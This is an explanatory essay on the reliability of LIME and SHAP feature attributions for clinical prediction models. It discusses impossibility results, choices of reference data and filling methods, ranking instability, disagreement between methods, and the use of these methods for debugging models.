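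SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients is a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slope along a straight path from a reference input to the case being explained.

The theorem is about questions such as whether a slightly higher lactate would raise or lower this patient's risk. Imagine a user who must answer "rising" or "falling" after seeing nothing but the contributions. The user may follow any rule, including one that involves chance. The rule's specificity is the probability that it answers "rising" when the model's output is rising, and its sensitivity is the probability that it answers "falling" when the output is falling. Bilodeau and colleagues take the worst case for each, over all the models that behave in that way near the patient. For any complete and linear method,

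$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A user who ignores the contributions and tosses a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of ½ each. A user who always answers "rising" has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. Both reach the bound, so no rule based on the contributions can guarantee better results than guessing.

The proof is easiest to follow for a model that uses only lactate. Linearity lets us treat the lactate function on its own, and completeness then makes its contribution equal to the patient's predicted risk minus the average predicted risk in the reference data. Suppose the patient has a lactate of 4.0 and a predicted risk of 0.30, while the reference patients all have a lactate below 3.0 and an average predicted risk of 0.20. Lactate's contribution for this patient is 0.10, whether the model would predict a risk of 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35 at a lactate of 4.5.

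The model could also give the reference patients different risks without changing its behaviour around 4.0. If those risks averaged 0.30, lactate's contribution would be zero, however steeply the risk rose near this patient.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any local behaviour can be combined with any contribution in this way. For every rising model there is therefore a falling model with the same contributions, and a rule based only on the contributions cannot distinguish them. If the rule correctly labels the falling model "falling" 70% of the time, it also gives the rising model that label 70% of the time, so it is right about the rising model only 30% of the time.

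### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the patient's value and that some of the reference data lie outside that neighbourhood. This is usually true of laboratory results. The proof covers continuous features, and Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to features with more than a few distinct values. They also apply the theorem to the cancer trials, but a trial either uses an entry criterion or does not, so that example seems to fall outside the stated assumptions. The regression tree is better evidence for the trials because its features are also yes/no.

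Second, the models under consideration must be flexible enough to behave differently near the patient than elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this, but linear models cannot because their slope is the same everywhere. A user who knows that the model is linear, and whether the patient's value is above or below average, can work out the direction from the contribution.

The essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* emphasises cases where the contributions do reflect how the model works. If a model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plotting a feature's SHAP contributions for many patients against its values reproduces the model's curve for that feature. The essay concedes that interpretation becomes "a bit tricky" when features interact. A doctor looking at one patient's contributions doesn't have the plot and can't tell from them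 whether the model contains interactions.

A more important limit is that the result concerns only the worst case. It proves that misleading pairs of models exist but doesn't show how often training produces them. A rule could be right about nearly every model hospitals use and still fail the theorem's test because of a few models that nobody would ever train.

Bilodeau and colleagues also measured average performance on curves of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a normal distribution. They compared the sign of the contribution at $x = 1$ with whether the curve was rising or falling there. With suitable reference data, the two disagreed for between 25% and 50% of the curves. These models are too simple for the main theorem to apply, so model flexibility isn't the only source of error. But the 25% figure depends on the chosen family of curves, and there is no reason to expect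 the same rate in a clinical model.

Their experiments, which come closer to practice, used five tabular datasets (the origin of wines, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in bacteria and the age of shellfish) and three standard sets of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and picked 20 test cases. They moved one feature at a time through 20 values, up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded how the output changed. They then tried to predict from the contributions whether increasing the feature raised the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it.

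SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all of these tests. The results were similar whether the feature moved by as little as 1% or as much as 50% of its range, so the poor performance was not just due to testing small changes. None of the datasets was clinical. Each feature in the image tests was a single pixel, so the results provide little evidence about explanations based on whole patches.

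LIME falls outside the theorem because its coefficients need not add up to a fixed total. LIME and methods based on the model's slope did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks, but no better than SHAP on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks trained on tables may have been simple enough for the local slope to be a good guide.

The standard LIME software for tables could perform quite differently from the version that produced the favourable results in these experiments. That version drew its copies from a narrow region around the case, while the standard software draws values from bins that span each feature's whole range.

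Of the two properties, *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps only linearity, calling completeness overly restrictive. The theorem then no longer applies, but the contributions lose their guaranteed sum, which distinguishes SHAP from LIME. Correlated features create a separate problem. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

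Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about a specific change by running the model on changed inputs. They calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect an X-ray model's dependence on a ten-pixel watermark over 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm, as long as the model's output cannot change too abruptly. A doctor usually has a much smaller question, such as how a different lactate value would affect the score, and can answer it directly by changing that value in the record and running the model once more.

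### Must an explanation of a black box be wrong?

Rudin objects more broadly that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about it in one case out of ten, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are cannot rely on any of its explanations.

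Rudin adds that a surrogate can match a model's predictions while using different features. COMPAS is a proprietary system that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, with race among the features, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use age and criminal history but not race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate can approximate the scores by using race.

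Explanations can also leave out too much to be useful. In Rudin's example, heat maps of a dog photograph show essentially the same evidence for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute", so they don't explain why the network would choose one label over the other. If an explanation seems odd, there are two models to troubleshoot, the original and the one that explains it. Rudin prefers interpretable models for important decisions, and suggests calling the output of explanation methods "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

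Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI*, gives the most detailed reply. He accepts that LIME's surrogate computes a different function from the black box and imitates it imperfectly, but argues that this does not prevent it from providing significant understanding. The ideal gas law, for example, helps students understand gases even though it treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract each other, which is not true of any real molecules. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, likewise argues that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth, and that the task is to separate useful idealizations from deceptive explanations.

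According to Fleisher, LIME's simplifications help in the same ways as simplifications in physics. A short linear formula is easy to grasp. Setting a feature to zero signals that it makes no important difference. Concentrating on cases close to the original draws attention to the changes people are most likely to care about.

This reply refutes the claim that an explanation must equal the model or be useless. "Must be wrong" also describes exact SHAP values poorly. Low blood pressure does raise the expected risk by 0.40 on average over the orders, and each symptom does raise the sickness score by 1 on average. These statements are true, though they leave out a great deal. The charge applies better to LIME's surrogate, which makes its own predictions and predicted an impossible negative risk for a patient with neither low blood pressure nor raised lactate.

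The COMPAS argument does not carry over well to LIME and SHAP either. ProPublica's model could show an effect of race that was really due to criminal history, because it was fitted to data on real people, in whom the two are correlated. LIME varies each feature independently of the others, and SHAP usually fills in missing features without regard to the values of the known ones. Both methods therefore give a feature that the black box never uses an attribution of zero, apart from sampling noise in LIME's fit.

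Rudin's objection about missing detail is much harder to answer. Physicists know under which conditions the gas law is roughly accurate, as Fleisher himself notes, but a doctor who sees "+1 for fever, +1 for cough" has no comparable knowledge about those numbers. The same numbers appear for both the points rule, which they describe very well, and the sickness score, which they describe very badly.

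LIME can at least provide a warning. Its surrogate for the sickness score, with the earlier weights, accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the copies' outputs, and a user who sees that figure should disregard the coefficients. The sum of SHAP's contributions gives no such warning, because it equals the output exactly whether or not the model is additive.

The regression tree also weakens Fleisher's point about zeros, because a zero is a helpful simplification only if it reliably marks a feature that makes no difference. SHAP gives zero to the one feature that matters in the tree. LIME, if it uses the earlier weights and treats a value of 0 as absent, gives that feature 0.17 and the irrelevant one 0.67. Fleisher argues that nothing in principle prevents such methods from producing understanding, but accepts that many current uses may lack adequate support. Rudin could therefore still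 be right about a particular explanation on a particular ward.

Making the explanations more accurate may not solve the problem. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) reports results from complexity theory showing that, for most non-trivial models, it is computationally intractable to generate explanations that are both interpretable and able to exactly reproduce the model's predictions.

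Even a perfect explanation of the model would not be enough for a doctor who wants a medical reason. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, consider a model that always predicts correctly and an explanation that describes it without error. Researchers can check the predictions against what happens in the world and the explanation against the model, but neither check tests whether the model reaches its answers by the process that produces the outcomes in the world. A more detailed description of the network does not help, because it is still a description of the network. Oh and Jin allow that such an explanation can suggest a hypothesis, which then needs support from existing theory, comparable systems or an experiment. Likewise, a large contribution from lactate can prompt a doctor to look for poor circulation,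 but the evidence for poor circulation has to come from the patient.

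## How much do the scores depend on choices made in computing them?

Even with a fixed model and a single patient, running LIME or SHAP involves several choices, each of which can change the contributions. Some choices change what the contributions measure, and others only add noise.

### Filling in a missing feature

SHAP fills in the features it treats as unknown with values from the reference data, taken either from patients who match on the known features or from all patients. These two choices can give very different scores when features are correlated.

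Suppose a model outputs 1 if creatinine is high and 0 if it is normal, and uses nothing else. The record also contains an estimate of how well the kidneys filter, which the laboratory calculates from creatinine. In this simplified example, the estimate is low whenever creatinine is high, and normal otherwise. Half of the reference patients have high creatinine, so the base value is 0.5. For a patient with high creatinine, the model outputs 1, so the SHAP values of the two features must add up to 0.5.

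Suppose first that SHAP matches patients on the known feature:

- Creatinine first: the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1, and the estimate then adds nothing.
- Estimate first: the expected output again rises from 0.5 to 1, because everyone with a low estimate has high creatinine. Creatinine then adds nothing.

Each feature gets the average, 0.25, although the model never uses the estimate.

If SHAP instead draws the missing value from all reference patients, knowing that the estimate is low doesn't change which creatinine values it draws, so the expected output stays at 0.5 until creatinine is known. Creatinine gets 0.5 and the estimate gets 0. But when only one feature is known, half of the records the software builds pair high creatinine with a normal estimate, or normal creatinine with a low one, which are combinations that no patient has.

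Researchers usually call filling with matching "conditional" and filling without matching "marginal". *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the same two-feature model, without the medical labels, to argue that marginal filling is correct.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should explain an algorithm, and an algorithm's inputs are just values that somebody enters. Anyone can enter a low filtration estimate with a normal creatinine and see what comes out. The biology that links the two doesn't affect how the program computes its output. Janzing and colleagues therefore think that Lundberg and Lee's conditional definition was wrong and that marginal filling, which Lundberg and Lee used as an approximation, was right. On their view, people who try to improve SHAP by approximating the conditional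 definition more closely are making it worse.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, extended Kernel SHAP with several ways of estimating how the missing features are distributed given the known ones. They warned that ignoring dependence between features can produce very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. However, they measured accuracy against the conditional definition, so a marginal value counts as an error whenever it differs from the conditional one, and someone who rejects that definition need not accept that the marginal value is wrong.

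The impossible patients are a more serious problem for marginal filling. They cause no trouble in the creatinine example because the model doesn't use the estimate. But suppose a second model outputs 1 only if creatinine is high *and* the estimate is low. The two models agree on every possible patient, but marginal filling gives creatinine 0.5 and the estimate 0 for the first model, and 0.25 each for the second. The scores differ only because the models give different outputs for impossible patients. Conditional filling gives each feature 0.25 for both models.

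Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, regard this as the clearest reason to avoid marginal filling. The training data contained no such records, so the model's output for them may be erratic. They tested this on 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features each. In 99% of the cases all 20 features moved together, and in the other 1% the first five moved opposite to the rest. They trained a model that identified these odd cases with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation of an odd case should therefore give the five largest contributions to those five features. With marginal filling, a quarter of the explanations failed this test when the data had very little noise, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. Conditional filling did far better at every noise level. Marginal filling failed because mixing values from two ordinary cases breaks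 the pattern that makes them ordinary, so the model often flagged the mixtures as odd.

Conditional filling also has a drawback, because it can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, using American health survey data. They trained a linear model on 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input. When they included it in the explanation, conditional SHAP gave it some of the credit because it is correlated with the inputs, and the other features' shares shrank, while marginal SHAP gave it zero.

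Chen and colleagues conclude that neither marginal nor conditional filling is right in general, and they illustrate this with two tasks. In the first, rejected loan applicants want to know what to change. The team ranked each applicant's features by contribution and set them to the average one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because changing a feature that the model doesn't use has no effect on the prediction. This result was almost guaranteed, since in a model built on a weighted sum, marginal filling gives the largest contribution to the feature whose reset to the average changes the score most. The second task was to find which genes affect the response to a leukaemia drug. The team took real measurements of 1,000 genes, picked 40 at random and simulated a response that depended only on those. Here the conditional ranking recovered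 more of the 40, because the fitted model had kept only some genes from each correlated group and conditional filling gave credit to the dropped ones as well.

A doctor who asks why the alert went off is in the applicant's position, and a researcher looking for a new marker of kidney failure is in the geneticist's. Marginal filling suits the doctor's question better, provided that the model behaves sensibly on odd combinations of values. A linear model does, but the chart would not show the doctor whether a large neural network does.

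Conditional contributions also describe the data more than the model in another respect. Frye and colleagues trained a model to predict whether people had taken LSD, based on their use of ten other drugs. They then trained a new model on each of the 1,024 groups of those ten features and used Shapley's rule to divide the resulting gains in accuracy among the features. The results agreed with the original model's conditional values, averaged over everyone. TreeSHAP's default way of following branches gave values closer to the marginal ones, although it looks like a form of conditional filling.

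Aas and colleagues also propose adding up the contributions of features that depend on each other and reporting one number for the group, which avoids part of the dispute. In the creatinine example, the kidney group gets 0.5 under either kind of filling. The group score doesn't show which of the two measurements the model used, but neither did the conditional values of 0.25 each.

Frye and colleagues note that someone can also deliberately build a model so that its explanations look harmless even though the model still depends on a sensitive attribute.

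### Adding what is known about causes

Conditional filling treats a correlation the same way whichever feature causes the other. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, instead ask what the other features would be if someone *set* the known ones to the patient's values. Setting creatinine to a high value would lower the estimate, because the laboratory calculates the estimate from creatinine, but overwriting the estimate would not change the creatinine in the blood.

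*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) instead drops the requirement that interchangeable features get equal contributions. It counts only orders in which causes come before their effects, so creatinine always comes first. The table shows each method applied to the model that uses only creatinine and to another that uses only the estimate.

| Method | Model uses creatinine: creatinine / estimate | Model uses the estimate: creatinine / estimate |
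|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.50 / 0 | 0 / 0.50 |
| Conditional | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| Causal, all orders | 0.50 / 0 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| Causes first | 0.50 / 0 | 0.50 / 0 |

For the model that uses only the estimate, creatinine's contribution can therefore be 0, 0.25 or 0.50. Every row has the same sum, so the sum doesn't help to choose between the rows.

Heskes and colleagues defend the causal versions with a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone. Suppose each degree adds 100 rentals a day, the average temperature is 12 degrees over the year, 4 in winter and 15 in autumn, and today it is 13. The model then predicts 100 more rentals than average. Marginal SHAP gives temperature +100 and season 0 in both winter and autumn. If the season is credited first, as a cause of temperature, a winter day gets −800 for season and +900 for temperature, while an autumn day gets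 +300 and −200. Most people would find this more natural, since 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for autumn. But these scores no longer describe the model, because season is not one of its inputs.

These methods need causal knowledge that the data alone may not supply. Heskes and colleagues construct four causal structures that produce the same data but different explanations. In one of their examples, a model predicts hours of sleep from sleep apnoea and ignores obesity. Obesity receives a causal contribution if it and apnoea make each other worse, but none if a shared genetic trait causes both. According to the documentation for *shapr* (2025), a software package that offers these variants, users therefore specify at least a partial causal order. For causal Shapley values, they also specify where there are hidden common causes.

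The causes-first version can change the scores even when the declared cause has no effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes/no features is "yes". For a case with an output of 1, ordinary SHAP gives each feature 0.25. If the user declares that the first feature causes the second, with an effect of zero strength, the causes-first version gives the first feature 0 and the second 0.50.

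### Compared with whom?

SHAP contributions always compare the patient with the reference data. In the earlier linear model, where each unit of lactate adds 0.05 to the risk, a patient with a lactate of 4.0 got +0.10 against an average of 2.0. Suppose that average came from all the hospital's patients. Against intensive care patients, whose average is 4.6, the contribution is 0.05 × (4.0 − 4.6) = −0.03. The same lactate value therefore raises the patient's predicted risk relative to the hospital average and lowers it relative to the intensive care average. A chart that shows either contribution without naming the reference group is easy to misread.

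Heskes and colleagues connect SHAP's comparison with reference data to a theory from psychology that people explain an event by contrasting it with what would have been normal. The reference data define what is normal. LIME makes a narrower comparison. In Aas and colleagues' example of predicting a driver's chance of crashing, SHAP compares the driver with everyone who has a licence, while LIME compares the driver only with similar drivers.

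Software usually uses a sample of the reference data to save time, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that repeated runs with different samples can produce different explanations of the same prediction. *The Attribution Impossibility* measured this effect in one neural network trained on a well-known breast cancer dataset with 30 features. It ran Kernel SHAP 20 times with different random reference samples, ranking the features each time by their average absolute contribution. With 50 reference cases per run, 47 of the 435 pairs of features had an unstable order, meaning it flipped at a rate above 10%. With 200 cases, only 18 did. This kind of noise is easy to reduce by using a larger sample, if there is enough computing time.

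A mismatch between populations is harder to fix. *RelShap* (2026) reports that choosing the training data or the full dataset as the reference makes a negligible difference when the two have similar distributions, but that a heavily skewed reference can substantially distort explanations. A hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere may well have a heavily skewed reference if it keeps the vendor's reference data.

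### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Hospitals update their models, and a new version may be just as accurate as the old one yet rank the features differently. In May 2026, *The Attribution Impossibility* proved that this is unavoidable for some correlated features. The theorem is about global rankings, which order the features by their importance over many patients, and it considers three properties:

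- A ranking is faithful to a model if it agrees with the importance scores for that model.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair. (Bilodeau and colleagues use "completeness" for contributions that add up, which is unrelated.)

The theorem assumes that training can produce one model in which creatinine is more important than the filtration estimate and another in which the estimate is more important. A complete ranking must place one of these features above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. A ranking that is both complete and stable is therefore wrong about one of the models, so it is not faithful. This is the whole proof, and it has been checked by computer.

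The theorem's conclusion therefore depends mostly on this assumption. The paper argues that the assumption holds whenever training is partly random, neither the procedure nor the type of model favours particular features, and the correlated features are equally informative. It doesn't hold if the hospital's procedure always yields the same model. Even when the theorem applies, SHAP's numbers for one fixed model may be exactly right.

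The measurements suggest that the problem is common. On the breast cancer data, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98. Across 50 retrained models, each a sum of many small decision trees, the order of these two features flipped at a rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Some of this instability came from changing the test cases along with the model. With fixed test cases, the number of unstable feature pairs in the dataset fell from 162 to 102. High correlation alone doesn't make the order unstable. Two other features with a correlation of 0.82 flipped at a rate of only 2%, because one was clearly more important.

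In a survey of 77 public datasets, 52 (68%) had at least one pair of correlated features whose order was unstable across 20 retrained models. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more. Six of the nine datasets described as healthcare-related had such a pair, although one of the nine is about software defects.

In a simulation of loan decisions, 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants would have received a different main reason for the rejection depending on which of 25 retrained models the bank used. A common switch was between salary and bonus, two of the five correlated kinds of income among the features.

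The proposed remedy is to train many models, average the absolute SHAP values, and report a tie where the order is still uncertain. Averaging 25 models brought the flip rate below 1% on artificial data, but it was still 30% for the perimeter and area of the nuclei. It fell to zero with 50, but the experiment had only 50 models, so there was no second average to compare with the first. An average over 25 models also describes what the training procedure tends to learn, while the doctor wants to know about the one model that scored the patient. For the doctor, it seems better to keep that model's values and say that creatinine and the filtration estimate are close to interchangeable.

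### LIME's neighbourhood and its random copies

LIME draws each feature's value separately, so some of the altered copies it sends to the model describe patients who could not exist. Its scores also depend on two settings, the width of the neighbourhood and the number of altered copies.

Lundberg and Lee's sickness score is a good test of the width. For a patient with both fever and cough, fever lowers the score by 3 if the cough stays and raises it by 5 if the cough is gone. LIME's coefficient for fever is a weighted average of these two effects. If removing a symptom multiplies a copy's weight by $\lambda = \exp(-1/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the width, the coefficient is

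$$\frac{-3 + 5\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

| Width σ | λ | Coefficient for fever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.1 | −2.27 |
| 1.20 | 0.5 | −0.33 |
| 1.40 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1.67 | 0.7 | +0.29 |
| very large | 1 | +1 |

Widening LIME's neighbourhood from 1.20 to 1.67 changes fever's coefficient from negative to positive. At 1.40, LIME assigns no importance to either symptom, although removing either one would take the score from 2 to 5. Garreau and von Luxburg also found, in a mathematical analysis, that poor parameter choices can make LIME miss important features. No width is correct in itself, because the width determines how far from the patient the explanation should apply. It is sensible to try several widths and distrust any coefficient whose sign changes.

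LIME's random copies add noise to its coefficients. For the patient with low blood pressure and raised lactate, the coefficient for blood pressure was 0.467. If LIME draws the four possible copies at random with equal chances, the typical error in that coefficient is about 0.019 with 100 copies and 0.003 with 5,000. The default of 5,000 for tables is ample for two features but may not be enough for fifty, and someone explaining a slow image network will be tempted to use far fewer.

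This noise arises because the surrogate doesn't fit the model exactly. If the effects of present and absent features simply added up, LIME would get the same surrogate from any sufficiently varied set of copies. When they don't, the surrogate depends on which copies LIME happened to draw. An explanation that changes from run to run is therefore also a sign that a weighted sum describes the model badly near this patient.

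Using four times as many copies halves the error. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but no more accurate, because every run then repeats the same sampling error. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, variants of the two methods, give each contribution an uncertainty range, so the reader can see when two bars are too close to rank. These ranges cover only sampling noise, so they would not show that another width gives fever the opposite sign.

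### Small changes in the patient

Two nearly identical patients can also get quite different explanations. LIME's bins for tabular data are one cause. In the earlier linear model, LIME compared the average of the patient's lactate bin with that of the other three. The bins had averages of 0.8, 1.2, 1.8 and 4.2. Suppose that the top bin starts at 2.4:

- lactate of 2.5, top bin: +0.15, as before
- lactate of 2.3, third bin: 0.05 × (1.8 − 2.07) = −0.01

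The model's predictions for these patients differ by only 0.01, as do their SHAP contributions (+0.025 and +0.015). LIME's jump is an artefact of binning and disappears when binning is turned off.

SHAP's contributions can jump because the model's prediction does. If the model with two findings counts lactate as raised from 2.4 upwards, a fall from 2.5 to 2.3 takes the predicted risk from 0.80 to 0.30. The contribution of low blood pressure also drops, from 0.40 to 0.20, although the blood pressure hasn't changed. The explanation correctly reflects the model's sharp threshold, though a nurse watching the chart might think it unreliable. Comparing the predictions usually shows whether a jump comes from the model or from the explanation method. If the explanation changed a lot and the prediction hardly at all, there is reason to suspect the method, though a model can also produce similar scores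 in different ways. Smoothing the explanations would make them look steadier in either case, but it would hide the threshold if the model has one.

### When two methods disagree

With so many choices, different methods often rank the features differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies who regularly used LIME, SHAP or similar tools. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) often found that the results disagreed.

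All but one of the interviewees said that values from different methods are not directly comparable. The interviewees looked instead for agreement on which features rank highest, in what order, and whether each raises or lowers the prediction. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. Suppose SHAP's top three features for a patient are lactate (+), blood pressure (+) and age (+), while LIME's are blood pressure (+), lactate (+) and creatinine (−).

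- Feature agreement is the share of top features that both lists contain, here 2/3.
- Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, here 0.
- Sign agreement counts shared features with the same sign, here 2/3.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign, here 0.
- Rank correlation compares the order of a set of features that the user selects.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs in such a set that both methods put in the same order.

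The team applied these measures to six explanation methods, eight models and four datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed for every type of model and data. According to the 2026 survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction in that study was below 0.5, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

Krishna and colleagues then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

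If we ask only which method is correct, there may be no principled answer. The survey calls that question usually ill-posed because each method defines importance through its own assumptions, and it proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions along with the results. Reporting them would settle many disputes, such as one over two SHAP charts that use different reference data. It helps less when people want to use the charts for the same purpose, such as finding out whether a patient's score would drop if their lactate were normal, because at most one answer to that question is right.

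More recent measurements suggest that correlated features cause part of the problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* compared TreeSHAP with permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much worse the model performs. Across retrained models for the breast cancer data, the order of the two features was unstable in 41% of pairs with TreeSHAP and in 91% with permutation importance. Of the 180 pairs that were unstable with TreeSHAP, 175 were also unstable with permutation importance. When two features carry nearly the same information, each method ranks them by slight differences, so two methods can easily rank them differently.

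### Conflicting explanations in intensive care

Clinicians have less time than data scientists to look into a conflict between explanations. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that warns up to eight hours before a patient deteriorates. For each of two patients, the participants saw the three main factors behind the alert according to each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but the second method didn't list it. For the other patient, both methods listed the vital sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

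The conflict did not bother most of them much, as long as the alerts were accurate. Twelve of the 14 said that an alert should prompt them to review the patient, whose condition involves far more than three factors. Three pointed out that different explanations can lead to the same clinical decision. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because the staff have to find out what is wrong anyway.

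This attitude is reasonable when the alert is right, and Rahman and colleagues deliberately chose cases in which it was. The interviews therefore can't show how clinicians would treat conflicting explanations of a false alarm, or of an alert that might be right or wrong. An explanation would be most useful when the clinician doesn't know if the alert is right, because they would have to use it to decide whether the model had detected a real problem.

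Some answers also suggest how clinicians might choose between two methods. A senior neonatal doctor preferred one explanation because "it fits with my ground truth", and 12 participants said that agreement with their own thinking builds trust. Clinicians who chose this way would pick the more plausible explanation, so if the model had relied on something no clinician would expect, they would reject the method that reported it.

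## What are LIME and SHAP good for?

LIME and SHAP are most useful to developers looking for faults in a model before anyone relies on it. A developer who finds a patient's ID number among the largest contributions to a prediction doesn't need to know how the model combines it with other features, because the model shouldn't be using it at all. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this kind of use in three experiments with people and got good results in all three.

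### The experiments in the LIME paper

Two of the experiments used messages from online discussion groups about Christianity and atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two subjects apart, and it classified 94.0% of the held-out test messages correctly. But LIME gave large contributions to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. To see how the classifier would do elsewhere, the team collected 819 web pages on each subject. The classifier got 57.3% of these pages right, compared with 50% for guessing.

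The team also trained a version after removing many of the misleading features by hand. This version did worse on the test messages (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone who went by test accuracy would choose the wrong classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to choose by looking at explanations instead. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each saw six messages, with up to six important words for each classifier shown side by side. In all four versions of the experiment, each with 100 people, participants were good at identifying the better classifier. They did best when they saw LIME explanations and the messages had been picked by a procedure that aimed to cover many important words without repetition.

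A cruder method, which removes the most influential words until the prediction changes, also worked well, so the result is better evidence for showing people the influential words than for LIME's way of finding them. The study also had no group that had to choose without explanations.

In the next experiment, ten workers tried to repair the worse classifier. Each looked at ten messages, with ten words shown for each, and marked the words the classifier should not use. The team retrained the classifier separately for each worker, showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more people, and repeated this once more, which produced 50 classifiers and then 250. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers didn't know these pages existed. With the better selection of messages, each chain of three workers removed about 200 words on average and took just under 11 minutes.

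In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On another 60 photographs, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

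Some of this change could have come from looking at the photographs twice, since no group looked twice without explanations, but a rise from 12 to 25 is hard to explain that way. The fault was also easy to find, because the snow was clearly visible and nearly half of the students had already suspected it.

### Why these tasks suit attribution

In all three experiments, people only had to notice an important feature that shouldn't matter. They didn't have to work out how features combine or whether a small increase in one would raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that contributions can't guarantee a correct answer to the second question. LIME is fairly good at the easier task of naming features. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on simple classifiers that used at most ten words per prediction, it found more than 90% of those words on average.

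A developer can also look at many cases to see whether a strange word in one message may be an accident or is part of a pattern across dozens of messages. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) criticises most work on image shortcuts for examining explanations one image at a time. It instead divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance across a whole dataset, and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings of different models.

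Health records suit this kind of debugging better than images do. In *Semantic match*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023) point out that a contribution from systolic blood pressure refers only to systolic blood pressure, whereas a single pixel means nothing by itself. Because the viewer of a heat map has to guess what the model responded to, they propose testing the guess in both directions. If a developer thinks a map highlights an animal's tail, other images with similar maps should also have highlighted tails, and other images with tails should produce similar maps.

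An attribution is more informative when it highlights an irrelevant feature than when it highlights a relevant one. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) compared two skin cancer models that both had an AUC of 85%. Heat maps, including some from Kernel SHAP, suggested that one model was using the dark corners of the photographs. The paper suggests ignoring a prediction if its map clearly highlights an irrelevant area. But a map that highlights the mole does not establish that the model has learned anything medically meaningful.

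### Using SHAP to build a readable model

SHAP can also help researchers design a model that is interpretable without SHAP. In *Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models*, Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) used the records of 220,341 people aged 50 or over in Lothian, the Scottish region around Edinburgh, to predict who would have a fall or a related injury within a year. Of these people, 8,489 (3.85%) did. The researchers first trained a random survival forest, a large collection of decision trees that predicts the time until an event. They then used the forest's SHAP values to improve a Cox model, a standard medical formula that multiplies a baseline risk by a factor for each predictor.

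Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, describe the rules for doing this in an earlier version of the work:

- Drop a feature if its contributions are negligible on average.
- Add a curved term if a feature's values hardly correlate with its contributions. This happens when both low and high values raise the risk.
- Add an interaction if a feature's contributions differ between groups of patients. An irregular heartbeat, for example, generally lowered the predicted risk for people under 65 and raised it for older people.

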